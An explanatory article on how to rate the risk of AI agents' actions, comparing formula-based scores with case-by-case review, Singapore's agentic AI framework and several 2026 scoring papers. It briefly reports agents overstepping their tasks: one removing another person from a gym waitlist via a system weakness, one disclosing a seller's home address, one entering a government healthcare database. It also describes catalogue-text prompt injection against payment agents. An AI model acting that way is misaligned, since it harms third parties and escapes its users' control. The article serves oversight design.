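# Scoring the Risk of Automated Actions: Explicit Attributes or Case-by-Case Judgement

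## Why automated actions are sorted by risk

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task over several steps and carries them out on real systems, for example by searching a database, changing a file, sending a message or making a payment. A company that runs an agent has to decide whether each step the agent proposes goes ahead at once, waits for somebody's approval, or does not happen. The two main ways to decide are to record some properties of the action and compute a rating from them with a published formula, or to have an expert, the user or a second AI model look at the action and make the decision.

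Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorts actions this way on its own IT help desk. Its account appears in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). An agent reads every internal request. Password resets, access requests and status questions make up 60% of tickets, and the agent handles these without an engineer, though the employee who asked confirms the fix. For another 30%, such as a failed connection between two programs or an update to the chart of accounts, the agent checks the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not act on the last 10%, which covers production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, offers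 the same three options as explicit settings for outside tools: allow, ask and deny.

### Checking everything, checking nothing

IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", even though having a person approve every step would be the simplest policy. One reason is that agents act faster than people can follow. Another is that people tire of a stream of requests and begin to approve them out of habit.

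Some figures on real use show how much of that checking would go to harmless steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents that run on the company's Claude models. By the account of Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, a software vendor's summary of that research, only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with some safeguard such as restricted permissions. Take a million such actions and suppose a reviewer spends thirty seconds on each. Checking them all takes about 8,300 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work. Checking the 8,000 irreversible ones takes about 67 hours. (The catch is that somebody has to find the 8,000 first, and finding them is already a rating.)

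The 0.8% figure should not be generalized too far. Nearly half of the tool use in Anthropic's data was software engineering, where people can test a change and roll it back. An agent that pays invoices or writes to customers would presumably take a larger share of steps that nobody can undo. Within coding, though, the pattern seems to hold. *Auto review*, which describes how the coding-tool maker Cursor uses an AI model to review agent actions, says that "only a small share" need review. Lists of pre-approved commands and sandboxing (running code in a closed environment where it cannot affect other systems) already cover many of the rest.

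Checking nothing also fails, because a harmless errand can contain a harmful step. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, from October 2026, recounts several cases. Someone in Australia had an agent book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent gave out the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller and arranged for a buyer to go there, without the seller's knowledge. In a more serious case, an experimental OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system, which The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* identifies as a national healthcare database. News reports like these can't show how often agents cause harm, since nobody counts the errands that go well. But they do show that a check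 would have to apply to the individual steps, because approving the request to book a class would have caught nothing. The harmful step in the gym case was a write to another customer's record, and in the Marketplace case it was the disclosure of personal data to an outsider.

### What exactly gets a rating

An *automated action* is a step that software takes on a real system without a person carrying it out. An agent usually acts through a *tool call*, in which the model outputs a request that names a tool (say, a function that resets passwords) and its inputs, and the surrounding software executes the request. The request can be checked before it is executed. A *permission* is a standing grant that lets a person, program or agent do something on a system, such as read a table but not write to it. Permissions apply before any sorting by risk, so only the actions they allow need a rating.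 If a help-desk agent has no access to the payroll database, its attempt to read salaries fails regardless of how risky the attempt is judged to be.

An *attribute* is a recorded property of an action that a rule can use. Two attributes recur in nearly every scheme. *Data sensitivity* is the class an organisation assigns to data based on the harm that its exposure, alteration or loss would do. A *privilege change* is a change to what a person, program or agent is allowed to do. Attributes must be defined in writing, including distinctions that an engineer would make without thinking. Dayos, for example, puts "access requests" in the tier that its agent handles alone and "permission modifications" in the tier that its agent never touches, even though granting an access request modifies a permission. Presumably the company means routine access to ordinary applications by the first term and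 something like administrator rights by the second.

A *reviewer* is a person or AI model that judges actions case by case. An AI model in this role is a *model reviewer*. A *threshold* is the attribute value at which an action's treatment changes. For example, if an agent needs approval only for invoice payments above a set amount, the payment's size is the attribute and that amount is the threshold.

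*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if an action went wrong, *likelihood* is the probability that it will, and *risk* combines the two, most commonly by multiplying them. Suppose an agent books one meeting in twenty at the wrong time, at a cost of $10 in wasted effort, and sends one payment in ten thousand to the wrong account, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per meeting and $5 per payment, so a payment is ten times as risky even though the agent gets it wrong 500 times less often. Many attributes affect only severity or only likelihood. A file's sensitivity, for example, affects how much harm a leak would do but doesn't make a leak more likely.

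It also matters whether the rating applies to an action, a system or a person. MSD, a pharmaceutical company in IMDA's case studies, rates whole systems. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency, puts the lower levels through a light approval process and requires automatic policy enforcement before it switches on the highest. Tencent rates kinds of action. By default, CodeBuddy may read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or make network requests. Approval to edit lasts only for that session. X0PA, a recruitment software company, has agents that rate people by producing matching scores for job candidates, but human recruiters decide who is shortlisted and who is finally selected.

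These ratings can differ, since a low-risk system may propose a high-risk action, as the gym agent did. A rating of a person is also a forecast, which that person may want to contest, while a reviewer can inspect a proposed action before it happens. Lessons from credit scoring or criminal courts, which rate people, therefore need some care when applied to tool calls.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the choice between formula and judgement as a choice between *rules* and *standards*. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature sets the limit in advance and the court only has to find out how fast the car went. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because the court decides what reasonable care required when it hears the case. For an agent, "refuse any deletion of restricted data" is a rule and "ask before doing anything risky" is a standard. A risk score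 is a rule, however many attributes it uses, and case-by-case judgement applies a standard.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, since someone has to investigate the cases and settle the answers beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people who are deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later applies the standard to what they did. It follows that the choice depends heavily on how often a kind of case comes up. Write *F* for the cost of drawing up the instrument, *c* for the cost of applying it once, and *n* for the number of cases. The rule is cheaper overall when

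*F*(rule) + *n* × *c*(rule) < *F*(standard) + *n* × *c*(standard),

which, provided the rule costs more to write and less to apply, comes to

*n* > [*F*(rule) − *F*(standard)] / [*c*(standard) − *c*(rule)].

In a hypothetical case, a security team can spend 100 hours writing and testing a scoring table, or 1 hour writing a short guideline for reviewers. Computing a score takes practically no time, while a reviewer needs three minutes (0.05 hours) per action. The table makes up for its extra 99 hours after 99 / 0.05 = 1,980 actions, which an agent that proposes 500 actions a day reaches within four days.

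The formula favours scores only when *n* is large, and *n* has to count cases that are alike. Password resets come in by the hundred, and one answer fits nearly all of them. A migration of the main customer database may happen once in three years, in circumstances that nobody foresaw when they wrote the table, so the 100 hours are of little use there. Saving time is therefore a reason to use rules for the frequent and uniform part of an agent's work and judgement for the rare and varied part, rather than one method for a whole company. The formula also leaves out the harm from wrong answers, and a disastrous deletion that a score lets through matters more than the minutes the score saved. Which method makes fewer mistakes is an empirical question that the formula does not address.

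Kaplow's second argument is that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is settled only after they act. Similarly, a published score lets developers build an agent that stays out of restricted data and know beforehand that its steps will run, whereas they would have to guess what a reviewer with discretion would allow.

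The legal analogy fails on timing. A court fills in a standard after the act, when it can only punish or compensate. A reviewer at an approval gate fills it in after the agent proposes an action but before the action is executed, so the reviewer can still prevent the harm, though the agent has to wait. A later audit is more like a court. Dayos also has one. Every two weeks, a designated reviewer goes through a sample of the tickets that the agent closed by itself. Reviewing them after the fact is tolerable because the company regards every action in that tier as reversible.

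*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes the precision of a legal command, meaning how finely it separates kinds of behaviour, from when that detail is supplied, before people act or afterwards. The two vary independently. A rule set in advance can be as crude as "Refuse all deletions" or as fine as a table with a different answer for each of several hundred combinations of data, action and privilege. A reviewer, likewise, may weigh twenty considerations or only one. People often object that scores are crude and miss the particulars, but that is at least as much a reason to improve the score as to use a reviewer. A reviewer can, however, respond to a feature that nobody thought of in advance, which a table cannot do.

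Real systems tend to combine fixed rules with case-by-case judgement. At Dayos, a rule set in advance determines how each type of ticket is treated. But tickets arrive as messages from colleagues, and the agent has to read each one and judge how urgent and complex it is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine access request, it will apply the access-request rule correctly but to the wrong kind of ticket.

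### Singapore's framework: factors without a formula

Official guidance on agents mostly names the attributes that matter and leaves the method to the organisation. Singapore's framework is a good example because it is more detailed than most policy statements. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), dates the launch to 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes the framework as non-binding.

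IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact (its word for severity) and lists factors for each. The table shows these factors with shortened versions of IMDA's examples.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Personal customer data |
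| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database; few tools | Writes to it; can use any interface |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails outside parties |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Internal, trusted sources | Outside services, the open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
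| Agent from an external party | Likelihood | Built in-house, fully visible | Vendor's agent, limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent, steps in sequence | Several agents that decide together |

IMDA calls the list non-exhaustive. It does not assign weights to the factors, points to the levels or a threshold to the total, and it does not specify how to combine likelihood with impact. This hardly matters in clear cases, but it makes some agents hard to compare. One agent might read personal customer data but follow a fixed procedure and be unable to change anything. Another might see only public information but email outsiders on its own judgement. The first is worse on sensitivity and the second on reversibility and autonomy, and the table gives no way to rank them overall. External access is also listed under both likelihood and impact, because an agent can take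 in hostile instructions from a web page and can leak data outwards. Anyone who turns the list into a score has to decide whether to count it twice.

In IMDA's case study, Dayos "scored" each type of ticket on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The third question concerns the company's capacity to check an action rather than the harm the action might do. IMDA's account doesn't include the scale or explain how the three scores produce a tier. It also gives no error rates for any tier, so the case is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme sorts well.

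On human approval IMDA is more specific. It suggests checkpoints for four groups of actions:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or anything that may trigger liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments;
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's scope of work;
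- whatever the user has chosen to reserve, for example purchases above a certain amount.

This list includes both rules and standards, in Kaplow's terms. A limit on purchases is a rule that a program can apply. "High-stakes" is a standard, and someone has to say what it covers. Atypical behaviour could be either. IMDA's example, a delivery route twice as long as the median, would work as a numerical threshold, but a program can apply it only if the organisation has a record of normal routes.

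IMDA generally prefers to enforce limits deterministically, by giving an agent no way to call a tool it should not use, rather than by telling it in the prompt to leave the tool alone. It recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable or when no approval policy covers the action. It accepts that model-based safeguards can work best for risks that fixed rules cannot easily define, such as harmful content. These recommendations concern how an organisation enforces a decision it has already made, so it could comply fully whether a formula or an engineer had decided that an action needed approval.

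Ministers have since kept to the same approach. In a written answer to Parliament in October 2026, reported by The Business Times, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that limits on AI should depend on how sensitive the data and systems are, how autonomous the AI is, and how severe and remediable any harm would be. She said that greater potential harm should require stronger safeguards. This principle orders actions by potential harm but provides no scale for measuring it. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported the same week that the government is reviewing its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents, so a more exact method may yet come. For now, two companies in Singapore could follow the guidance fully and still treat the same email differently, with one sending it at once and the other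 holding it for approval.

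## How a score is computed from attributes

A risk score uses a formula to decide questions that IMDA's factors leave open, such as whether an agent may email a confidential file to an outsider without approval. Whoever writes the formula must choose the attributes, define the levels each attribute can take, give each level a number, choose how to combine the numbers, set the thresholds, and attach a consequence to each range of scores. A program can then do the arithmetic, but people make all six decisions, most of which have more than one defensible answer.

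A small invented score will serve as the running example. It adds three numbers and multiplies the total by ten:

risk score = 10 × (S + A + P)

S stands for data sensitivity, A for the type of action and P for the privilege change. Each runs from 0 to 3.

| Number | S: data sensitivity | A: type of action | P: privilege change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public | Read | None |
| 1 | Internal | Reversible write | Access to one resource |
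| 2 | Confidential | Send outside | Access to a class of resources |
| 3 | Restricted | Irreversible delete | Administrator rights |

An action that scores below 30 runs at once. From 30 to 50 it needs approval, and from 60 the system refuses it. (Scores come in tens, so nothing lands between 50 and 60.)

### Six decisions

An attribute must be something software can read before the action runs, such as the label on a file, the name of the tool or the address in the "to" field, so "would embarrass the company" doesn't qualify. The three attributes in the example all concern how much harm the action could do, and none concerns how likely the agent is to get it wrong. Strictly speaking, the example therefore measures severity rather than risk, and a deletion gets the same score whether a well-tested script or an experimental agent proposes it.

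The levels need written definitions that cover where "internal" ends and "confidential" begins, and how to classify awkward cases. For example, if an agent moves a file to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, the action is a reversible write until the bin empties and an irreversible delete afterwards.

Numbering the four levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes every step the same size, which is easy to overlook because it is the usual way to count. Going from public to internal data adds 10 points, and so does going from confidential to restricted, although many companies would consider the last step far more serious. The numbering also gives the three attributes equal weight, so a one-step drop in sensitivity exactly offsets a one-step rise in privilege.

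To combine the numbers, the example adds them. Multiplying by ten changes nothing except the look of the result.

Three attributes with four levels each give 64 possible combinations. With thresholds at 30 and 60, ten of these run immediately, 34 need approval and 20 are refused. Raising the approval threshold to 40 would let twenty run immediately, including reading a restricted record. These counts don't show how often each combination occurs. The original ten might cover most of what an agent does in a day, since they include reading and editing ordinary internal files. Thresholds also depend on factors unrelated to harm. A team that can handle 50 approval requests a day but receives 400 will be tempted to raise the approval threshold to a number that reflects its workload but looks just as official.

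Finally, each range of scores needs a consequence. The example has three, but a designer could also let an action run with extra logging, delay it for an hour, remove the sensitive parts of a message, or ask for two approvals.

Here is how the score works out for four actions:

- An agent emails a confidential customer list to an outside address: 10 × (2 + 2 + 0) = 40.
- It grants somebody administrator rights on an internal test system: 10 × (1 + 1 + 3) = 50. The grant counts as a reversible write because an administrator can revoke it.
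- It deletes an internal storage volume: 10 × (1 + 3 + 0) = 40.
- It reads a restricted record: 10 × (3 + 0 + 0) = 30.

All four need approval. If the reviewer has time for only some of them, the grant comes first and the read comes last.

### The same facts in a different order

Addition is one way to combine the three numbers. A designer could also use only the largest, or multiply them as (1 + S) × (1 + A) × (1 + P), where adding 1 to each keeps a single zero from making the whole score zero.

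| Action | S, A, P | 10 × sum | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant administrator rights on a test system | 1, 1, 3 | 50 | 3 | 16 |
| Email a confidential list outside | 2, 2, 0 | 40 | 2 | 9 |
| Delete an internal storage volume | 1, 3, 0 | 40 | 3 | 8 |
| Read a restricted record | 3, 0, 0 | 30 | 3 | 4 |

The ranking differs between the columns, even though the facts about the actions are the same. The email ties with the deletion under the sum, comes just ahead of it under the product, and drops to last place under the maximum. Reading the restricted record ranks last under the sum and the product but ties for first under the maximum.

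This can change whether an action needs approval. Suppose the company uses the maximum and requires approval at 3. The agent can then send the confidential list to an outsider without approval, but needs approval to read a single restricted record. The company could lower the threshold to 2, but then sending a public brochure to a customer would need approval too, because "send outside" scores 2 whatever the agent sends. Under the sum, the brochure scores 20 and can be sent without approval.

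Each formula reflects an assumption about how harms combine. Adding the attribute values lets enough low values offset a high one. Taking the maximum makes an action severe if any one attribute is severe, and further bad attributes add nothing. Multiplying the values makes each bad attribute worsen the effect of the others. For example, going from public to internal data doubles the product, adding one point to the score for a plain read and 16 points for a deletion that also grants administrator rights.

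Ranking actions by (1 + S) × (1 + A) × (1 + P) gives the same order as adding three numbers in which the levels are worth 0, 1, 1.585 and 2 (logarithms to base 2) instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With those values, the email scores 1.585 + 1.585 = 3.17 and the deletion scores 1 + 2 = 3. Choosing a formula is therefore partly a choice of numbers for the levels, and a team that argues about whether to add or multiply may be disagreeing about how much worse restricted data is than confidential data.

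Some rankings don't depend on such choices. If one action is at least as high as another on every attribute and higher on at least one, no formula that rises with each attribute will put it lower. For example, no such formula will put emailing a restricted list outside (3, 2, 0) below emailing a confidential one (2, 2, 0). But each of the four actions in the table is higher than each of the others on at least one attribute and lower on at least one other, so their order comes entirely from the formula. The 64 possible combinations form 2,016 pairs, and the attributes alone determine the order in 936 of them, or 46%. For the rest, somebody has to decide how to trade one attribute against another. A reviewer who compares two such actions makes the same trade without writing it down.

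### The high water mark

The US government uses the maximum on a large scale. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), a 2004 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells federal agencies how to rate the information they hold. For each type of information, the agency rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read it), integrity (somebody improperly alters or destroys it) and availability (people can't get at it when they need it). The rating is low for a limited effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. A system that holds several types of information gets the highest of their ratings for each kind of loss, which the standard calls the "high water mark".

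One of the standard's examples is a power plant whose control system holds both sensor data and routine administrative information. Disclosure of the sensor data matters little, but a loss of its integrity or availability rates high. The administrative information rates low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for the other two. A companion standard from 2006, FIPS 200, takes the highest of the three ratings as the system's overall level, which determines the minimum set of security controls. The plant's system is therefore high-impact, although most of the information on it may be harmless.

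Taking the maximum makes sense for a shared system, because an intruder who gets in can target the most valuable thing there. Averaging would be a mistake, since an agency could then lower the rating of its control system by storing more low-rated files on it. But the maximum is coarse. A system with one high rating ends up at the same level as a system with three, and one sensitive file raises the requirements for everything stored beside it.

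In the standard's own power plant example, the plant's management reviews the computed result and changes it. They raise the confidentiality rating from low to moderate, reasoning that disclosing how the system works could do more damage than disclosing any single item on it.

A designer can also use both methods in one score. If an agent writes a report from a public web page and a restricted record, the natural choice for the report's S is the higher of the two sources' values. The example score would then use a maximum to set S and a sum to combine S, A and P.

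### What is wrong with adding ranks

The levels of the example score are *ordinal*, which means that they have an order but no known distances between them. Restricted data is more sensitive than confidential data, but by an unspecified amount. The four levels could be numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 or 0, 1, 2, 4 without changing their order, but the results would differ. If irreversible deletion counts as 4, the deletion of the storage volume scores 50 and ranks above the email. If confidential data counts as 3 and restricted data as 4, the email scores 50 and ranks above the deletion. Both changes keep the levels in order, so the tie at 40 resulted from the choice of numbers.

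The maximum works better here because renumbering the levels in the same way for all three attributes doesn't change how actions rank. But using it still assumes that levels match across attributes, so that restricted data, irreversible deletion and administrator rights are equally serious. The fact that each is the fourth of four levels is weak evidence for this.

The best-known criticism of this kind of arithmetic is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Tony Cox. A risk matrix is a grid that gives each combination of likelihood and severity a rating, such as low, medium or high. Cox treated the true risk as probability times consequence and examined how well the ratings match it. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that they sometimes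 give the larger risk the lower rating.

One of Cox's examples uses the simplest possible matrix. Probability and consequence both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as high above 0.5. A hazard is rated low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are. Suppose the more probable hazards are milder, with probability always equal to 0.75 minus consequence. A hazard with probability 0.6 and consequence 0.15 has a true risk (probability times consequence) of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with 0.375 on both has a true risk of about 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. In fact, every hazard rated medium in this example is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless", since a manager who followed this one would do worse than one who tossed a coin.

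The example depends on probability and consequence moving in opposite directions, which is not unusual for agents. The meetings and payments in the previous section follow the same pattern, probably because developers take more care over payments.

A defender of scores can reply that sorting actions requires less accuracy than measuring their risk. If a company uses the example score only to decide which actions wait for approval, it isn't claiming that an action at 60 is twice as risky as one at 30. The numbers can be wrong by a factor of ten as long as each action falls on the correct side of the threshold. When a score has only a few attributes, people can check this directly. They can print all 64 combinations with their outcomes, review them in an afternoon, and correct any that look wrong with a hard rule such as "confidential data never leaves without approval". The formula is then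 just a short way to write a table that somebody has checked row by row, so objections to the arithmetic matter much less.

The reply has merit, but it doesn't answer Cox's example. His matrix fails at sorting as well as measuring, because it puts the larger risks in the lower category. The afternoon's check works only while the table is small. Ten attributes at three levels give 59,049 combinations, which is more than anyone will read through. The reply also no longer holds once an organisation treats the score as a quantity, for example by averaging it across departments or reporting that "total agent risk fell by 20%", because two actions scored at 30 are not in any known sense equal to one scored at 60.

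### From clearances to risk budgets

People who controlled access to classified documents wanted to measure risk as a quantity. Traditionally, a person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its classification and they have permission for its subject area. These rules apply however urgent the need or small the danger. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, argued in *Horizontal Integration* that the rules kept useful information from people who needed it. The report proposed that agencies measure the risk of giving access, decide how much risk is acceptable, and then share information right up to that level. Agencies could distribute the risk as tokens, which each unit would spend on the access it most wanted.

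Risk scores have to meet a much stricter standard in a token scheme than in sorting. If ten tokens allow access to either one very sensitive document or ten mildly sensitive ones, the very sensitive document has to be about ten times as risky as each of the others. Otherwise the same budget permits far more risk with one set of documents than with another.

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), by Pau-Chen Cheng of IBM and his colleagues, defines the risk of an access as the value of the information times the probability of its unauthorised disclosure. Value rises by a constant factor with each level of classification. The probability depends on the gap between the reader's clearance and the document's level, and follows an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for a well-cleared reader to close to one for a badly under-cleared reader. If the factor is 10, a 1% chance of leaking a document counts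 the same as a 10% chance of leaking one a level below. The complaint about ordinal levels does not apply here, because the designers state how far apart the levels are, though they may be wrong. Cheng and his colleagues chose the shape of the curve to have properties that a sensible measure ought to have, rather than fitting it to records of leaks.

The scheme has two thresholds. The system grants access below a "soft boundary" and refuses it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it grants access under conditions that grow stricter as the risk rises, such as closer auditing or a deduction from the reader's risk allowance. This resembles "run, ask, refuse" for agents, except that the middle band doesn't have to involve a person.

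### Scores built for agents

Many more scoring designs for agents have appeared in 2026, and five of them give a fair idea of the range. None of the five papers tests its score against harm that agents caused. They test things like whether two formulas agree or whether the score matches expert opinion. These are easier to check, but they don't show that higher scores go with more damage.

Some designs rate a whole agent before anyone connects it to real systems. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a "bill of materials" for agents, a structured file that lists what an agent may access, remember and change. From this file a program computes a score out of 100 with six inputs:

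- how autonomous the agent is;
- the risk tier of its most dangerous tool;
- the sensitivity of its data;
- its exposure to outside systems;
- whether it keeps a memory between sessions;
- weak governance, which goes up if, for example, high-risk tools lack approval gates, nobody keeps logs or there is no emergency stop.

The second input to the larger formula is a high water mark. The last input measures the safeguards around the agent, not the agent itself, so a company can lower the score by adding an approval gate without removing any of the agent's tools.

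Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents on six attributes. The average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest, at 71.0. It was the only agent in the "High" band. None were in "Critical" or "Low", so the other twelve were in the two middle bands. The paper also defines a high-risk group by only two attributes, autonomy and tool tier, and that group contains seven of the 13 agents, compared with one in the "High" band.

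To check that their results didn't depend on one formula, Dutta and Moharir wrote a second scorer that subtracts penalties and uses different weights. The rankings from the two scorers had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The labels matched for only six of the 13 agents (46%). Low agreement on labels is to be expected when most agents sit close together in two neighbouring bands, since a few points can move an agent from one band to the other. Dutta and Moharir conclude that the score is suitable for triage and for noticing changes, and that people need to calibrate the thresholds. That seems right, though even the 0.73 correlation is between two formulas written by the same two people, who could have the same blind spots in both.

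The evidence that the program detects changes is better. The team made 33 alterations to the agents' files, such as adding a tool or switching off logging, and the program detected and correctly classified all of them. Recorded attributes have this advantage with any formula, because two versions of a file are easy to compare. However, the test covers only changes that appear in the files, and the files are only as reliable as the declarations in them.

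Banks already keep inventories of their statistical models and now have agents to add. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows how badly a plain sum can go wrong for these agents. The plain formula multiplies an agent's potential impact by its autonomy, then adds points for each tool. The business owner rates impact from 1 to 10, and a senior risk officer countersigns. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 points (reading internal data) and 5 points (an irreversible write such as a trade).

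An agent that only indexes documents, with impact 2, autonomy 1 and 60 read-only tools, scores 2 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 32 under the plain formula. An agent that warns of breached trading limits, with impact 7, autonomy 3 and 9.5 tool points, scores 7 × 3 + 9.5 = 30.5. The indexer scores higher only because it has so many harmless tools.

To fix this, the paper caps the tool points at 20 and gives them 40% of the weight, with the other 60% on impact times autonomy. The indexer's score falls to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, and the alerting agent scores 16.4. Agents scoring below 15.2 go into the lowest tier, and those scoring 28.5 or more go into the highest. Tools can now add at most 8 points, so they cannot move an agent out of the lowest tier on their own.

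Because tool points are capped at 20, an agent with four tools that can each do something irreversible gets the same tool points as one with forty tools that only read. If the business owner underrates the impact of an agent that can make wire transfers, the tool points are too small to correct the mistake. Multiplying impact by autonomy also treats ranks as quantities. An agent with impact 5 and autonomy 2 gets the same 10 points as one with impact 2 and autonomy 5, and it would be surprising if those were equally dangerous. Narayanan and Nagaraj tried the framework on a simulated inventory of 17 agents, and they say that a real bank would need to set the cap from its own operational data.

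Other scores rate ways of attacking an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is a project of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It starts from the score that security teams already use for the severity of software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System or CVSS, and brings in features specific to agents. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, applied version 0.5 to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They listed 48 threats and scored each with

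AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) / 2 × ThM × MF,

rounded to one decimal place. AARS is the sum of ten factors, among them autonomy, tool use, memory and opacity, each worth 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. ThM is lower when attackers have not yet used the threat in practice. Aviv and colleagues set it to 0.97 throughout, the value for attacks that exist as demonstrations. MF is lower when defences are in place, and they set it to 1 because they wanted to rank the threats before any defences.

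One threat is that a malicious merchant plants text in a product catalogue, which the shopping agent reads before it draws up the payment authorisation. The CVSS base score is 8.3 and the ten factors add up to 6.5, so the result is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which falls in the High band because that band starts at 7.0. If a rater marked one of the ten factors half a point lower, the result would be 6.9 and the threat would be Medium.

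Taking the average has odder effects than that. Replaying a payment authorisation that the user gave only once has a CVSS base score of 8.9, higher than the poisoned catalogue's, but it gets only 6.3 overall because it depends less on what is peculiar to agents. If several agents work together, the attacker can replay the authorisation through all of them at once, so one more factor applies and the score rises to 6.7. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agentic factors would get 4.9, in the Medium band. The paper explains that averaging keeps the result between 0 and 10 and weights the CVSS and agentic parts equally. But if an attacker can empty an account through an ordinary software bug, it is hard to see why the lack of any agentic feature should halve the score. A designer who thought of the agentic factors as making a flaw worse could have used them only to add to the base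 score.

Eight of the 48 threats reached the High band. Aviv and colleagues built a test version of the payment system and demonstrated attacks that cover all eight, which is evidence that these threats are possible. Because the demonstrations cover only High-rated threats, they don't test whether the score separates dangerous threats from less dangerous ones. They were also run on a test system, since no complete public deployment existed.

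The designs closest to the example score rate single actions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes a weighted score with four parts as part of its Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy. Two of the parts, data sensitivity and the irreversibility of the action, correspond roughly to S and A. The third is how far the request departs from the agent's normal behaviour, for example in its timing, recipient or volume of data. The fourth is how well the request fits the agent's assigned task. The paper's motivating case is an agent with permission to send email. A check on permissions alone treats an ordinary message the same as financial projections sent to an outsider at an unusual hour.

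Each organisation sets its own weights. The paper suggests that one with classified government data might put more weight on sensitivity and a financial firm more on irreversibility. Two companies can therefore use the same published method and rank the four example actions differently. If a company counts S double, the email, the grant and the restricted read tie at 60 and the deletion comes last with 50. If it counts A double, the deletion comes first with 70, the email and the grant get 60, and the restricted read comes last with 30.

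In this proposal, when a request scores high, a separate AI model first compares it with the written description of the agent's task. If the request fits, it may go ahead with extra logging; otherwise the system refuses it or asks a human. The checking model has to run separately from the agent, because a malicious instruction that has fooled the agent might also fool a checker that reads the same material. Kurtz and Krawiecka call the dimensions, weights and thresholds provisional and say they need testing in real deployments.

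GuardianAgent, a working program described in *Guardian Agent* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026), inspects text before it leaves a web browser and allows, rewrites or blocks it. It computes a score by multiplying three numbers: the likelihood that the transmission violates the website's privacy policy, the sensitivity of the data, and a factor for how transparent the policy is. The sensitivity is adjusted for who receives the data, for what purpose, and whether the user started the transmission. Passwords and other credentials have a sensitivity of 1.00, email addresses 0.55 and cookies 0.20. These weights are better sourced than those of most scores, because the paper supports many of them with sources such as NIST guidance, European data protection law or earlier privacy research.

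The thresholds also depend on how sensitive the data is. At a score of 0.3, the program rewrites a message containing credentials but allows one containing only cookies. At 0.6, it blocks the message with credentials and rewrites the one with cookies. Sensitivity therefore counts twice, in the score and in the threshold, which is a deliberate precaution here.

In one test, the team ran the same 200 texts through four contexts, with the likelihood of a violation fixed at 0.7. The program allowed all 200 when the text stayed with the website for an ordinary function. It rewrote 98% when the text went to a service provider for analytics, blocked 99.5% when it went to an advertiser for profiling, and blocked all of them when it went to a data broker. The average score was 0.909 for both the advertiser and the data broker, although the broker has the higher weight for transmission risk, presumably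 because adjusted sensitivity can't exceed 1 and had reached that limit in both cases. The loss of detail does no harm here because the program blocks nearly all the texts in both cases, so the defence that a score only has to sort works well.

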